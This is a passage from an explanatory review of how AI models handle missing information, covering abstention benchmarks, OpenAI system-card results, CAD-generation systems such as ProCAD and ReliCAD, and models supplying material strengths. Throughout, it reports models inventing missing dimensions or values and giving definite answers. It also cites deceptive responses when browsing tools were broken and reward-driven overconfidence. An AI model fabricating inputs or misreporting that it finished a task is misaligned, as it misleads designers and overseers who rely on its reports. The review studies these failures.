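Among Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, size had almost no effect on average recall. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning did worse than the models they were built from, by an average of 24%. They also did worse in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. The reasoning models often invented the missing part of the problem and then gave a definite answer.

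Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training improved abstention on most kinds of question, but abstention on questions with missing context fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suggest this happened because the training examples included few incomplete questions. Abstention fell again when the developers rewarded the model for answers that could be checked as correct. Scoring alone does not easily explain the first drop, which came before those rewards. A model trained on thousands of answered questions and very few requests for more information can learn by imitation to answer everything.

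When the researchers let one model reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, its accuracy on answerable problems rose, but its abstention rate stayed flat or fell. The reasoning text often expressed doubt but ended in a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have an internal signal of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) therefore measures separately how often models notice the missing condition and how often they abstain.

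Adding a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's request) that described when to abstain raised recall without causing many more unnecessary refusals. At least some of the failure therefore came from how the models interpreted the task.

OpenAI tested its models on chart questions from the CharXiv benchmark with every image removed, which is similar to a common engineering mistake, forgetting to attach a drawing. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI reported that its earlier reasoning model, o3, gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

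According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), models may learn during training to be overconfident, even when their reasoning shows doubt, because successful attempts earn a high reward. OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, including requests with important content removed and tools that returned errors, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not finish. With the new rewards, the rate of deceptive responses when browsing tools were broken fell from 61% to 11%.

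Abstention improved less on questions less like the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, recall rose from 0.44 for o3 to 0.53 for the GPT-5 reasoning model, which still answered almost half of the questions it should have declined. A missing image is also easier to notice than a missing number in a paragraph, so 9% is probably too optimistic for missing dimensions.

The improvement did not last, either. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that December, gives results for the next two versions on the missing-image test:

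| Prompts | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient output format | 34.1% | 54% |

OpenAI attributed the increase to some prompts that demanded a fixed format, such as a single integer, which GPT-5.2 followed instead of abstaining. A form with a required number field puts the same pressure on a model. The format can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose under lenient prompts. Over the same period, OpenAI's estimate of deceptive responses in real use fell from 7.7% to 1.6%, so a model can become more honest on average while getting worse at reporting a missing input.

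Later results are also mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) reported that on health questions the model asked for much less context than GPT-5.2 and did worse when information might be missing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released later in 2026, reports a 4.2% rate on an internal hallucination benchmark, against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the page, Astra uses context to fill in routine gaps and asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. That is sensible for an office assistant, but in engineering it is hard to know which gaps are routine, since a missing temper looks minor and can decide whether the bracket is strong enough.

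### Whether fabrication is inevitable

Some theorists argue that no amount of training can eliminate hallucination. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, base their case on computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot do. They number all possible models and inputs, then define the correct answers so that the answer to input 1 differs from model 1's output, the answer to input 2 differs from model 2's output, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong on at least one input, however well it was trained.

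They extend this to infinitely many errors per model. The printed proof has a slip. Its rule for choosing which model to contradict, k mod (k + 1), always equals k and so reaches each model only once. A rule that returns to every model infinitely often would repair the proof. They also use the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever finish. Turing proved that no program can answer this correctly in every case, so a model that always answers must be wrong infinitely often.

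These proofs count any output that differs from the correct answer as a hallucination. If a model replies "I don't know" to its assigned input, the first proof sets the correct answer for that input to something else, so the reply counts as a failure. In the halting proof, the model can output only 0 or 1, so it cannot decline. The theorems establish that no model can answer every question correctly, but they do not show that a model must ever state something false. Mohsin and colleagues note that a model facing an undecidable question could refuse to answer, though it would then be incomplete.

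Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a system that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and answers "I don't know" to everything else. This is consistent with their bound, because such a system is badly calibrated as an imitation of ordinary text, which makes δ large. An engineering version would return a hole diameter only when it found one on the issued drawing.

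Caution makes an assistant less useful because it will decline some questions it could have answered, such as a hole spacing that follows from the plate length and the edge distances. Similarly, Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Losing some correct answers is usually better than receiving some invented ones when a machinist will cut to the dimension, but it may not be for early sketches.

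A model does not need to be very capable to decline questions it can't answer. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, at 8%. It can hardly know as much as the leading models, so it must be declining most of the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

OpenAI's missing-image results also suggest that models fill gaps because of how they are rewarded, not because they inevitably must. The company changed what it rewarded, and the rate fell from 87% to 9%. Two versions later the rate was back at 89% for prompts with a strict format, though the later tests may have counted responses somewhat differently. A mathematical limit would not move like that between releases, but a trade-off between following instructions and admitting gaps easily could. Other researchers have trained models directly to abstain. *Training Language Models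 to Fail Gracefully* (2026) teaches a fixed "I don't know" response, and *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) rewards efficient reasoning.

Access to documents reduces the number of guesses a model has to make, but it doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever a search fails to produce a confident answer. An assistant that searches the project folder for the bracket drawing and finds nothing is in that position.

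## Missing dimensions in computer-aided design

A CAD script has no way to draw a hole of unknown size. Suppose the balcony bracket is a plate 80 mm long, 40 mm wide and 8 mm thick, with two bolt holes 50 mm apart, and the designer has given every dimension except the hole diameter. In CadQuery, the program takes two lines:

```
plate = cq.Workplane("XY").box(80, 40, 8)
bracket = plate.faces(">Z").workplane().pushPoints([(-25, 0), (25, 0)]).hole(14)
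```

If the parentheses after "hole" are empty, Python stops with an error and no part appears. If they contain 11, 13 or 14, the script runs and the bracket looks finished on the screen.

A model could write a script that stops with the message "hole diameter not given". Most tests of CAD models would count that as a failure but pass a script with an invented diameter, because they measure the share of programs that run.

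Tests also compare the finished shape with a reference, but a hole of the wrong size barely affects the result. One common score is intersection over union (IoU), which divides the volume two shapes share by the total volume they cover together. If the drawing specifies 14 mm holes and the model writes 11 mm, the correct bracket has a volume of about 23,140 mm³ and the model's has about 24,080 mm³. The correct bracket lies entirely inside the model's, so the IoU is 0.96 out of 1, even though a 12 mm bolt will not fit through the model's holes.

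An invented diameter can also change dimensions that the designer did supply. During refinement, LLMForge, the system that de Curtò and colleagues tested, instructs the model to keep each hole at least 1.5 times the largest hole radius from the edge. The bracket's hole centres are 15 mm from the ends, so an 11 mm hole needs 8.25 mm of clearance and has 9.5 mm, but a 14 mm hole needs 10.5 mm and has only 8 mm. To follow the rule with 14 mm holes, the model would have to reduce the hole spacing from 50 to 45 mm, and the holes would no longer line up with those in the post.

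LLMForge's bolt table can't settle the diameter, since the request names no bolt, so someone has to ask.

### A system that asks before it draws

Yuan and colleagues built ProCAD, which divides the work between two models. A clarifying agent checks the user's description for missing, conflicting or impossible dimensions and asks the user about them. A coding agent then writes the CadQuery program from the corrected description. Both are fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model.

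Let p be the original description and h the questions and answers so far. At each step, the clarifying agent has (p, h) to work from and takes one of two actions:

- ACCEPT: pass a final description to the coding agent.
- ASK(u): put question u to the user and add the answer to h.

The aim is to maximise the reward

R = −CD(y) − λC(h).

Here y is the finished program and CD(y) is the Chamfer distance between its shape and the intended one. To calculate this distance, software typically samples points on both surfaces, measures how far each point is from the nearest point on the other surface, and averages the results, often after squaring them. C(h) is the burden of the questions, such as the number of rounds or the delay. The weight λ sets how much that burden counts relative to an error in the shape. If λ is 0, the agent loses nothing by asking about everything. If λ is very large, it does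 best to accept the description without asking anything and let the coding agent guess.

Yuan and colleagues trained the agent to imitate 6,063 examples rather than training it directly on this reward. About half of the examples were complete descriptions that the agent should accept unchanged. They assumed that users can answer any clear question correctly, in which case extra rounds only add to the burden, so the agent learned to ask all its questions in one message and then accept.

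The researchers used GPT-5-mini to create flawed descriptions by removing dimensions from verified descriptions or adding conflicting dimensions. GPT-5-mini also simulated the user in the main test, using the original description to answer questions. The table gives Chamfer distances multiplied by 1,000, and lower values are better.

| Who asks | Who writes the program | Mean distance | Median distance | Invalid programs |
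|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.80 | 0.19 | 14.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.10 | 0.09 | 4.8% |
| ProCAD | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ProCAD | 2.69 | 0.08 | 2.3% |
| ProCAD | ProCAD | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.9% |

Most of the improvement came from asking questions. Claude's mean error fell by 60% when it asked before writing the program, and fell further, from 3.10 to 0.85, when ProCAD asked instead. Using ProCAD's coding agent as well made a smaller difference to the shape. The medians differ much less than the means, so the largest gains were on a minority of badly wrong parts.

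The share of invalid programs is a poor measure of how a system handles missing dimensions. Claude alone produced invalid programs for 12.9% of descriptions even in a separate test where every description was complete.

In two of the test cases, the coding agent invented dimensions that the description left out. One description of a rod gave its length but not its radius or exact position. Claude, acting as the clarifying agent, accepted it as complete, so the coding agent made up the missing values. The resulting shape was about 280 times further from the target than the one ProCAD produced after asking for them. A description of an L-shaped block lacked a corner coordinate and the thickness. Claude asked only about the corner, so the coding agent guessed the thickness. ProCAD asked about both and got the right thickness, 73.

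Asking about one gap and guessing the others works badly. In a further experiment on descriptions with several flaws, Claude had to ask a single question and use its own judgement for the rest. The mean distance was 4.07, compared with 1.87 when it could ask everything at once. Spreading the questions over several rounds didn't help (1.96). A compulsory follow-up round raised the share of flaws resolved only from 80% to 81%, and the whole process took nearly three times as long.

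### How far the ProCAD results carry over

Yuan and colleagues also ran a study with people, based on 100 examples. Annotators wrote the flawed descriptions and answered the questions, and CAD experts scored the exchanges. ProCAD's coding agent wrote all the programs. ProCAD kept its advantage in shape, with a mean distance of 1.28 when it asked the questions, against 9.72 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the next best. But 12.2% of the programs were invalid, the same as with Claude, whereas ProCAD's invalid rate had been very low in the tests without people.

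The human study is small, and its exact size is unclear. The published invalid rates are not whole percentages, as they would be with exactly 100 outcomes. They fit 41 or 82 outcomes, or more than 100 if several people rewrote each example.

The make-up of the main test set is also unclear, because the paper describes it in three ways. In the text, about half the descriptions are complete and half are flawed. A table caption labels all 2,469 ambiguous, and an appendix lists 1,000 complete descriptions, 1,065 with missing dimensions and 404 with conflicts. The appendix is probably right, because its counts fit the overall failure rate in the paper. ProCAD failed on 1.8% of descriptions with one flaw and 22.9% of those with two, which, with the appendix's counts, gives 180 failures among 1,469 flawed descriptions, or 12.3%, the same as the overall rate.

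ProCAD's score for resolving flaws was 0.93 with simulated users and 0.79 with people. In the simulated test, an agent gets full marks for accepting a complete description. The test set contains 1,000 complete descriptions, so an agent that never asked a question would still score 0.41. Part of the drop may therefore come from a different mix of descriptions rather than from real users being harder to deal with.

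The failure rates also suggest that ProCAD would struggle with a request like the bracket specification, which has four gaps. If it detected each flaw independently, its 98.2% success rate on requests with one flaw would imply about 96% on requests with two. The actual rate was 77.1%. Nearly all the failures came from asking too few questions, so in those cases ProCAD seems to stop checking once it has found one flaw to ask about.

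Yuan and colleagues kept a flawed description only if it made the coding agent's shape at least ten times worse than the original description did. That rule excludes descriptions whose missing information the agent guessed well, which makes asking look more valuable than it would be on ordinary requests. It also excludes many flaws in small features that matter in practice. Changing the bracket's holes from 14 to 11 mm moves so little of the surface that a description missing only the diameter would probably not qualify.

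The assumption that users know the answers holds for a designer who forgot to type a number, but not for one who hasn't chosen the bolt yet and may answer a direct question with a guess.

### Invented parameters and violated requirements

A large Chamfer distance shows that a shape is wrong but not why. In *Toward Engineering AGI*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models 101 design tasks in nine fields, including structures, robotics and chip design, tested the answers mostly in simulations, and labelled the causes of failure by hand. The best model passed 34% of the time. The "hallucination" label covers equations, parameters and designs that neither the task nor engineering knowledge supports.

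| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Missing domain knowledge | 31.9% | 30.7% |
| Violated constraint | 31.9% | 36.0% |
| Overreliance on prior knowledge | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Hallucination, including fabricated parameters | 12.4% | 13.2% |
| Computation error | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| Other | 1.7% | 2.6% |

A failed answer could have several labels, yet each column adds up to 100%, so the percentages are shares of all labels. The share of failed answers that contained something fabricated may be higher. Some fabrications, such as a customary hole diameter, may also be in the row for prior knowledge, which covers memorised solutions that a model did not adapt to the task.

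The figures probably understate the problem for incomplete requests in two other ways. Guo and colleagues labelled only failures, so the figures exclude invented parameters that passed the simulation. They had also checked the tasks for missing information and filled any gaps they found, so the models invented parameters even when they had what they needed. However, both models date from 2025, and newer ones may make a different mix of errors.

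*CADENGBENCH* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) measured how often models break design requirements, which people could easily confuse with inventing dimensions. Eight models wrote CadQuery programs for 300 parts, 2,400 programs in all. Only 1,030 ran and produced a valid solid, and only 432 of those passed every check, so 58% of the working programs broke at least one requirement. The checks covered stated requirements, such as overall dimensions and the number and size of holes, and general manufacturing limits, such as a minimum wall thickness of 1 mm and a minimum hole diameter of 2 mm.

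Those programs contradicted a number or rule, whereas an invented dimension supplies a number that the request left out. One sample request in the benchmark is for a parallel key, a small bar that locks a shaft to a wheel. It specifies an envelope of 23.55 × 2.36 × 2.36 mm, chamfered (bevelled) ends and a groove, but not the size of the chamfers or the groove, so every model has to make those up. The part can still pass if its overall size is right and its walls are thick enough. The benchmark would count a program with several invented dimensions as a success, so 432 is not the number of programs without invented dimensions.

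A program can also contain an invented relationship between dimensions. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, a part had a flange (a projecting rim) with an adjustable radius. The generated program tied the circle of bolt holes to that radius, although the two should have been independent. At the smallest setting, the simulated stress was 3.43 megapascals, compared with 1.15 for the reference part. A reviewer who checked the part only at its default size could miss the error, which appears when the radius is changed.

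### When the system completes the specification itself

Another approach is to write a full specification before drawing anything. *ReliCAD* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses the mismatch between a language model's probabilistic output and the exact instructions that CAD software needs. The system, which runs on GPT-5.5, turns a request into an itemised specification, plans the order of construction and builds the part in commercial CAD software. It then checks the part against the specification and makes up to three rounds of repairs.

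While writing the specification, ReliCAD looks for missing critical dimensions, unclear references and conflicts. It then "completes or revises uncertain information accordingly", with no step for asking the user. If a later check traces an error to an incomplete request, the system revises the specification again.

For the bracket, ReliCAD might add a hole diameter of 13 mm to the specification, cut 13 mm holes and confirm that they match. The check would correctly show that the holes match the system's own guess, but the user would still not know what diameter the drawing requires.

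On 1,000 test descriptions, ReliCAD produced valid parts 99.8% of the time, with an average IoU of 0.875. GPT-5.5 working in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reached 98.5% and 0.858 with the same CAD commands. The researchers told Codex not to ask for clarification, so the comparison shows which system works better without a user. It doesn't show whether asking questions would have produced better results than either system. When the researchers removed the specification and planning steps from ReliCAD, its results fell to 96.1% and 0.843. An explicit specification is useful, and it would be a good place to mark which values came from the user and which the system added.

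ReliCAD's editing results show how hard it is to score responses to incomplete requests by comparing shapes. Its IoU was 0.906 on edits with detailed instructions but 0.634 on a second set of edits. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the difference to vague instructions that allow several valid results, while the test compares each edit with just one. This scoring can mark a reasonable assumption as wrong and can also reward a lucky guess.

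Wrong information in a specification can do more harm than missing information. Xiao (2026), in *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning*, trained a small model to complete partly written CAD programs using a header that listed features such as "circle" or "thin". When the header belonged to a different part, the results matched the intended features less well than those of a model trained without headers.

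Xiao also trained a control model on shuffled headers, so it could not learn any link between header and part. Among programs that ran, replacing the right header with a wrong one cut the normally trained model's feature score by 0.326 and the control's by 0.007. The normally trained model had learned to build what its header listed, even when the header was wrong. Format checks would not have caught the wrong headers, because each was a genuine header from another part. The headers describe rough features, not dimensions, and the model has only 1.5 billion parameters, so the effect may be smaller in a system like ReliCAD. Still, the results suggest that a guess entered early can be built into the part instead of corrected later.

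### Reading dimensions from drawings

A bracket's hole diameter may be missing from one view of a drawing but given in another view, a table or a note. An assistant that overlooks it will either wrongly report the diameter as missing or invent a value it could have copied.

Current models overlook a lot in engineering drawings. *MechVQA* (2026), a benchmark of about 3,300 mechanical drawings and 21,000 questions, describes general-purpose models as brittle on such drawings. *LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 377 questions about 107 complete sheets from mechanical, architectural and transport projects. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 52.65% correct overall and 58.81% on mechanical drawings. An answer counted only if all its essential content was right, and many questions required several steps of reasoning, so a model would probably do better at reading one labelled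 diameter.

Reading the characters was the smallest source of error. In a sample of errors, Li and colleagues attributed 12.1% to misunderstanding a local detail, 17.2% to linking information to the wrong object, 47.3% to misreading how parts of the drawing relate to each other and 23.4% to failing to combine the evidence. A model might therefore read "14" correctly but assign it to the wrong hole. A reviewer may be less likely to suspect this error than an unsourced number, because the 14 does appear on the drawing.

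Adding four overlapping close-ups to the whole sheet raised the average score of four models from 36.4% to 49.3%. Searching for several relevant regions and rereading them gave 49.7%. However, a simpler method that picked out likely target regions and reread them lowered the score on mechanical drawings from 44.1% to 36.5%, perhaps because the model often picked the wrong place. An assistant should therefore search the whole sheet in close-up before it reports a dimension as missing.

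These scores do not measure how often a model invents a missing dimension, because Li and colleagues kept only questions with a definite answer in the drawing. *From Drawings to Decisions* (2025) presents a system for extracting manufacturing data from drawings and includes hallucination rate as one of its four measures. A direct test would be to delete some dimensions from real drawings and record whether the model reports them missing.

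Models are also unreliable at visually checking a finished part against a drawing. In *Blueprint2CAD*, Valverde, Xie-Li and colleagues (2026) gave six models a line drawing and a shaded image and asked whether both showed the same part. Accuracy ranged from 0.52 to 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and no model reached 0.70 even with step-by-step reasoning. The task was difficult, since most matching pairs showed the part from different sides. But a model that often cannot recognise the part is unlikely to notice that its holes are 11 mm wide instead of 14. Software can measure the holes in the CAD file exactly, as Singh and colleagues' benchmark does, but it needs the diameter from the drawing to check whether they are correct.

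## Missing material properties

People usually notice a hole of the wrong size at assembly, because the bolt doesn't fit. But a bracket cut from soft aluminium fits as well as one cut from hard aluminium, so nobody may notice the difference until the guard is under load.

The balcony request specifies the material only as "6061 aluminium". If the designer asks for its yield strength, the stress at which the metal starts to deform permanently, an assistant will probably give 276 megapascals (MPa). This figure is published, but it is a typical value for the T6 temper at room temperature, and the request doesn't specify a temper.

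### One alloy, many strengths

The figures below come from the ASM Handbook Committee's *Properties of Wrought Aluminum and Aluminum Alloys* (1990), a standard reference work. The thickness row gives minimum values for the related alloy 6101, and the other rows give typical values.

| What changes | Metal | Yield strength (MPa) |
|---|---|---|
| Temper | 6061 in the O (soft), T4 and T6 tempers | 55, 145, 276 |
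| Temperature | 6061-T6 at 24, 149 and 204 °C | 276, 214, 103 |
| Surface layer | 6061-T6 bare, then clad in another alloy | 276, 255 |
| Thickness | 6101-T61 extrusions up to about 19, 38 and 51 mm | 103, 76, 55 |

The T6 temper is five times as strong as the soft one.

A rolled metal's properties can also depend on direction, because rolling stretches its grains. ASTM, a standards body, lists limits for aluminium sheet and plate by the axis of the test piece. A 2014 edition of its standard, since replaced, requires one aircraft alloy (2124-T851, 25 to 50 mm thick) to have a yield strength of at least 395 MPa both along and across the plate. The alloy must stretch at least 5% before breaking when pulled along the plate, but only 4% when pulled across it.

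The test method also affects the reported strength. Aluminium has no sharp yield point, so laboratories usually report its yield strength as the stress that leaves a permanent stretch of 0.2%. The ASM handbook's high-temperature figures are the lowest strengths after up to 10,000 hours at the stated temperature, with a fixed rate of loading. A shorter exposure could give a higher figure for the same metal.

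### Typical values, minimums and design values

Even when all these conditions are fixed, a published strength can mean several things.

A typical value is roughly an average. United Aluminum's *Aluminum ALLOY 6061 Data Sheet* states that its typical figures are not guaranteed, are mostly averages across various sizes and methods of manufacture, and should not be used for design. Aerospace Metals' *Aluminum 6061 T6 6061 T651* (2023) lists a yield strength of 276 MPa, marks it "Typical" and labels data from the source of that figure "NOT FOR DESIGN". Typical values also differ between sources. For soft 6061, MakeItFrom's *6061-O Aluminum* gives a yield strength of 76 MPa, while the ASM handbook gives 55 MPa.

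A specified minimum is a limit that the supplier's metal must meet. For 6061-T6 pipe, the 2012 edition of ASTM's specification sets a minimum yield strength of 240 MPa. Some products have no specified minimum. For soft 6061 extrusions, the Aluminum Association's *Errata* (2021) gives a maximum yield strength of 16.0 thousand pounds per square inch (about 110 MPa) but no minimum. If a model enters 55 MPa as the "minimum yield strength" of this metal, it presents a typical value as a guarantee that the table doesn't contain.

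A statistical design value comes from test results and allows for variation in the metal. Engineers use two standard levels:

- An A-basis value is one that at least 99% of the material should equal or exceed, with 95% confidence.
- A B-basis value is one that at least 90% of the material should equal or exceed, with 95% confidence.

The confidence level allows for the fact that a laboratory tests only a sample. If the strengths follow a normal distribution, the design value is

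x̄ − k × s,

where x̄ is the average of the test results, s is their standard deviation and k is a factor that depends on the level and the number of tests. Suppose the average is 276 MPa and the standard deviation is 10 MPa. With 30 tests, k is about 3.06 for A-basis and 1.78 for B-basis, which gives 245 and 258 MPa. With only 10 tests, the factors rise to 3.98 and 2.36, and the values fall to 236 and 252 MPa. Nobody can work out either value from the average alone.

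The right level depends on the structure as well as the metal. The US rule for large aircraft, eCFR's *Material strength properties and material design values*, requires the 99% level where the failure of a single member would make the component lose its structural integrity. It allows the 90% level where other members would safely take over the load. The rule doesn't apply to balconies, but it shows that one batch of metal can have two correct design values.

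Suppose the highest stress in the bracket under the design load is 170 MPa, and the project requires a yield strength at least 1.5 times that, or 255 MPa.

| Strength used in the check | Value (MPa) | Ratio to the stress | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T6, typical | 276 | 1.62 | Passes |
| T6, specified minimum for pipe | 240 | 1.41 | Fails |
| T4, typical | 145 | 0.85 | Bracket deforms permanently |
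| O, typical | 55 | 0.32 | Bracket deforms permanently |

The typical value is correct and has a source, but a designer who used it would accept a bracket that fails when checked against the minimum. The pipe limit is only a substitute, because the bracket is a flat plate 8 mm thick and the designer needs the limit for plate of that thickness.

### Consistent answers that are wrong

An easy way to check a doubtful answer is to ask the question again and see whether the answer changes. Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) found in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* that this check can fail for numbers. They tested 25 language models, in more than 200 versions with and without fine-tuning, on four tasks. In two tasks, the models answered in words, completing facts about materials and assigning a compound to one of seven crystal systems. In the other two, they gave numbers for the band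 gap, which is the energy in electronvolts (eV) an electron needs before it can carry current, and the dielectric constant, which measures how a material responds to an electric field.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | Best result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Completing facts | 2–6% correct | 68% correct |
| Crystal system | 13–39% correct | 66% correct |
| Band gap | Error of 1.3 eV (GPT-4.1) and 2.2 eV (Llama-2-13B) | Error of 0.70 eV |
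| Dielectric constant | Error of 5.4 to 29 | Error of 1.8 |

(The errors are root mean square errors.)

For the numerical tasks, the models received only a chemical formula. Venugopal and colleagues acknowledge that a formula does not determine either property, since both also depend on crystal structure and processing. The task resembles asking for the strength of 6061 aluminum without giving its temper. The results don't show how often models declined to answer, because the study left out items where a model gave no readable answer in any run.

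They asked each question ten times and calculated the entropy of the answers:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of runs that gave answer i. If all ten runs give 276 MPa, H is 0. If five give 276 and five give 240, H is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). On the word tasks, models without fine-tuning had low accuracy and high entropy, so the scatter was a useful warning. On the number tasks, they often had low entropy and large errors, which Venugopal and colleagues call "confident hallucination". Fine-tuning reduced the errors but changed the entropy unpredictably. It rose by 99% for GPT-4o on band gaps and fell by 92% for Zephyr-7B.

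Asking a model the same question ten times shows how concentrated its probabilities are. If hundreds of data sheets in the training text give 276 MPa as the yield strength of 6061 aluminum, the model will probably repeat that number each time. None of the ten prompts states the temper, so ten identical answers are no better evidence than one.

The experiment's low temperature probably exaggerated the agreement. Temperature controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens, and at the experiment's setting of 0.1, the software in effect raises each probability to the tenth power and rescales the results. A model that gave 276 a probability of 0.5 and 240 a probability of 0.4 would answer 276 about nine times in ten. But temperature can't explain all of the agreement, because the word tasks used the same setting and their answers still varied.

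Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, got better results from repeating questions, using newer models and a temperature of 0.7. Comparing eight answers exposed 86% of the wrong molecular formulas for rarer compounds. The models had probably never learned these formulas, so their guesses varied, as when Kalai and colleagues got three different birthdays from one model. The same check was nearly useless for formation energy (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements), where it flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct answers.

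Polat and colleagues also give a reason to doubt the size of the band-gap errors. Venugopal and colleagues graded answers against values computed with density functional theory, a method of simulating electrons whose common version puts band gaps 1 to 2 eV below measured ones. When Polat and colleagues compared their models' answers with such computed values, 107 of the 116 apparent errors were correct experimental values. Some of the errors in the 25-model study may have the same cause, and fine-tuning may have partly taught the models to give computed values instead of measured ones.

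The 25-model study used older models, from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to GPT-4.1, so its error rates say little about current ones.

### Real numbers from the wrong sample

A model that has the source documents can still attach a value to the wrong material. *Reliable End-to-End Material Information Extraction from the Literature* (Wang, Raj and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's o3-mini, now an old model, to extract data from 100 papers on complex alloys. The papers described 396 materials, and the researchers wanted 47 items for each, from composition to strength.

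Their best system made 40 errors in material properties. Ten were omissions, five were unjustified calculations, and the other 25 were confusions, mostly assigning one material's property to another. In one paper, an alloy had a hardness of 330 before ageing, a heat treatment that strengthens it, and 380 after 50 hours of ageing. The model gave 330 as the hardness of a partly aged sample. Giving soft 6061 aluminium the strength of another temper would be a similar error.

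Incomplete data caused other confusions. Papers often report every property for the main samples and only a few for the rest, and the model sometimes filled the gaps with values from the better-documented samples. Those values are fabricated because nothing in the paper supports them for the samples they were assigned to. Like a dimension assigned to the wrong hole, they are hard to catch because the numbers do appear in the source.

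The unjustified calculations also started from real numbers. One paper gave a base strength of 165 MPa and a contribution of 244.3 MPa from small particles in the metal. The model added them and reported 409 MPa as a measured strength. When a paper listed one component at 20% of a material, the model often assigned the other 80% to the main component, ignoring any components the paper hadn't reported. Wang and colleagues call this "completion bias" and attribute it to training on complete datasets.

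They compared three designs. The simplest extracted everything in one pass. The second worked in stages, extracting composition and processing first, then internal structure, then properties, and finally checking the whole record. The third added source tracking, which made the model record the supporting text for every value and carry it through the later stages.

| | One pass | Stages | Stages with source tracking |
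|---|---|---|---|
| Materials missed, out of 396 | 37 | 43 | 13 |
| Reported property values found | 89.6% | 94.4% | 99.1% |
| Extracted property values that were correct | 97.8% | 97.0% | 94.1% |

(The percentages are averages over ten properties and exclude missed materials.)

Source tracking helped the model keep track of labels such as "the FSA specimen", which are meaningless without the surrounding text. The one-pass design also listed 12 materials that the researchers had not made, while the source-tracked design listed none. The paper's claim of "zero false positives" refers to materials, not to individual values.

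Property values became less reliable, however. For strength measured away from room temperature, the share of correct values fell from 100% with one pass to 83.3% with source tracking, possibly because the system found more materials with little documentation and had more missing values to fill in. Recording the source passage lets a reviewer check a value quickly, but the model can still pick the wrong passage.

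### Checking values after the model has written them

Another approach is to let the model answer and then look for errors. *HalluMat* (Vangala, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that asks the model the same question several times, uses token probabilities to measure its uncertainty and looks for contradictions. If these checks raise doubts, the detector searches sources such as Google Scholar and Wikipedia, and another model judges whether the retrieved text supports the answer. The detector also links similar statements in a graph, so that inconsistent ones stand out, then calculates a reliability score and treats anything below 0.5 as a hallucination.

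Vangala and colleagues report a 30% improvement, but they describe it as a lower hallucination rate in one place and as better factual reliability in another, and they do not give rates before and after. Their results for the detector are more informative. It classified 82.2% of answers correctly, with a precision of 71.2% and a recall of 62.03%, so roughly three in ten of its flags were false alarms and it missed nearly four in ten hallucinations. The answers came from LLaMA-2, a model from 2023.

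The order of the stages is a weakness for material properties because the detector consults outside sources only when the internal checks raise doubts. A model that always gives 276 MPa could pass without any lookup. The dataset's labels also depend on how closely an answer's meaning matches a reference text, and two sentences that differ only in a strength value are likely to look very similar.

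Polat and colleagues' verifier picks out claims it can check and compares them with outside databases such as PubChem and the Materials Project. If a claim fails, the verifier gives the model the reference value and prompts it to answer again. Across four models and 528 prompts, this reduced the error rate for molecular formulas from 22% to 4%. Most of the gain came from the two open-weight models. Qwen3-235B's error rate fell from 46% to 1% and DeepSeek v4 Pro's from 20% to 2%, while GPT-5.5's was only 1% to begin with.

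Polat and colleagues argue that the hard part is detecting errors, not repairing them. Let e₀ be the error rate before checking, r_d the share of wrong claims that the verifier detects, and r_p the share of those that the model then corrects. Let φ be the share of correct claims that the verifier flags by mistake, and ρ the share of those that the model spoils when it answers again. The error rate afterwards is

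e₁ = e₀(1 − r_d × r_p) + (1 − e₀) × φ × ρ.

For molecular formulas, the initial error rate e₀ was 0.22, the detection rate r_d was 0.82 and the repair rate r_p was 0.97. If false alarms do negligible harm, the error rate after detection and repair, e₁, is 0.045, close to the observed 4%. Across the kinds of claim tested, repair worked 80 to 97% of the time, but detection ranged from 19 to 94%.

Formation energy was at the bottom of that range, with 19% detection, and its error rate fell only from 31% to 24%. If repair works 90% of the time there, the formula gives an error rate of about 26%, and perfect repair would lower it only to 25%. Raising detection to 82%, with repair still at 90%, would lower it to 8%.

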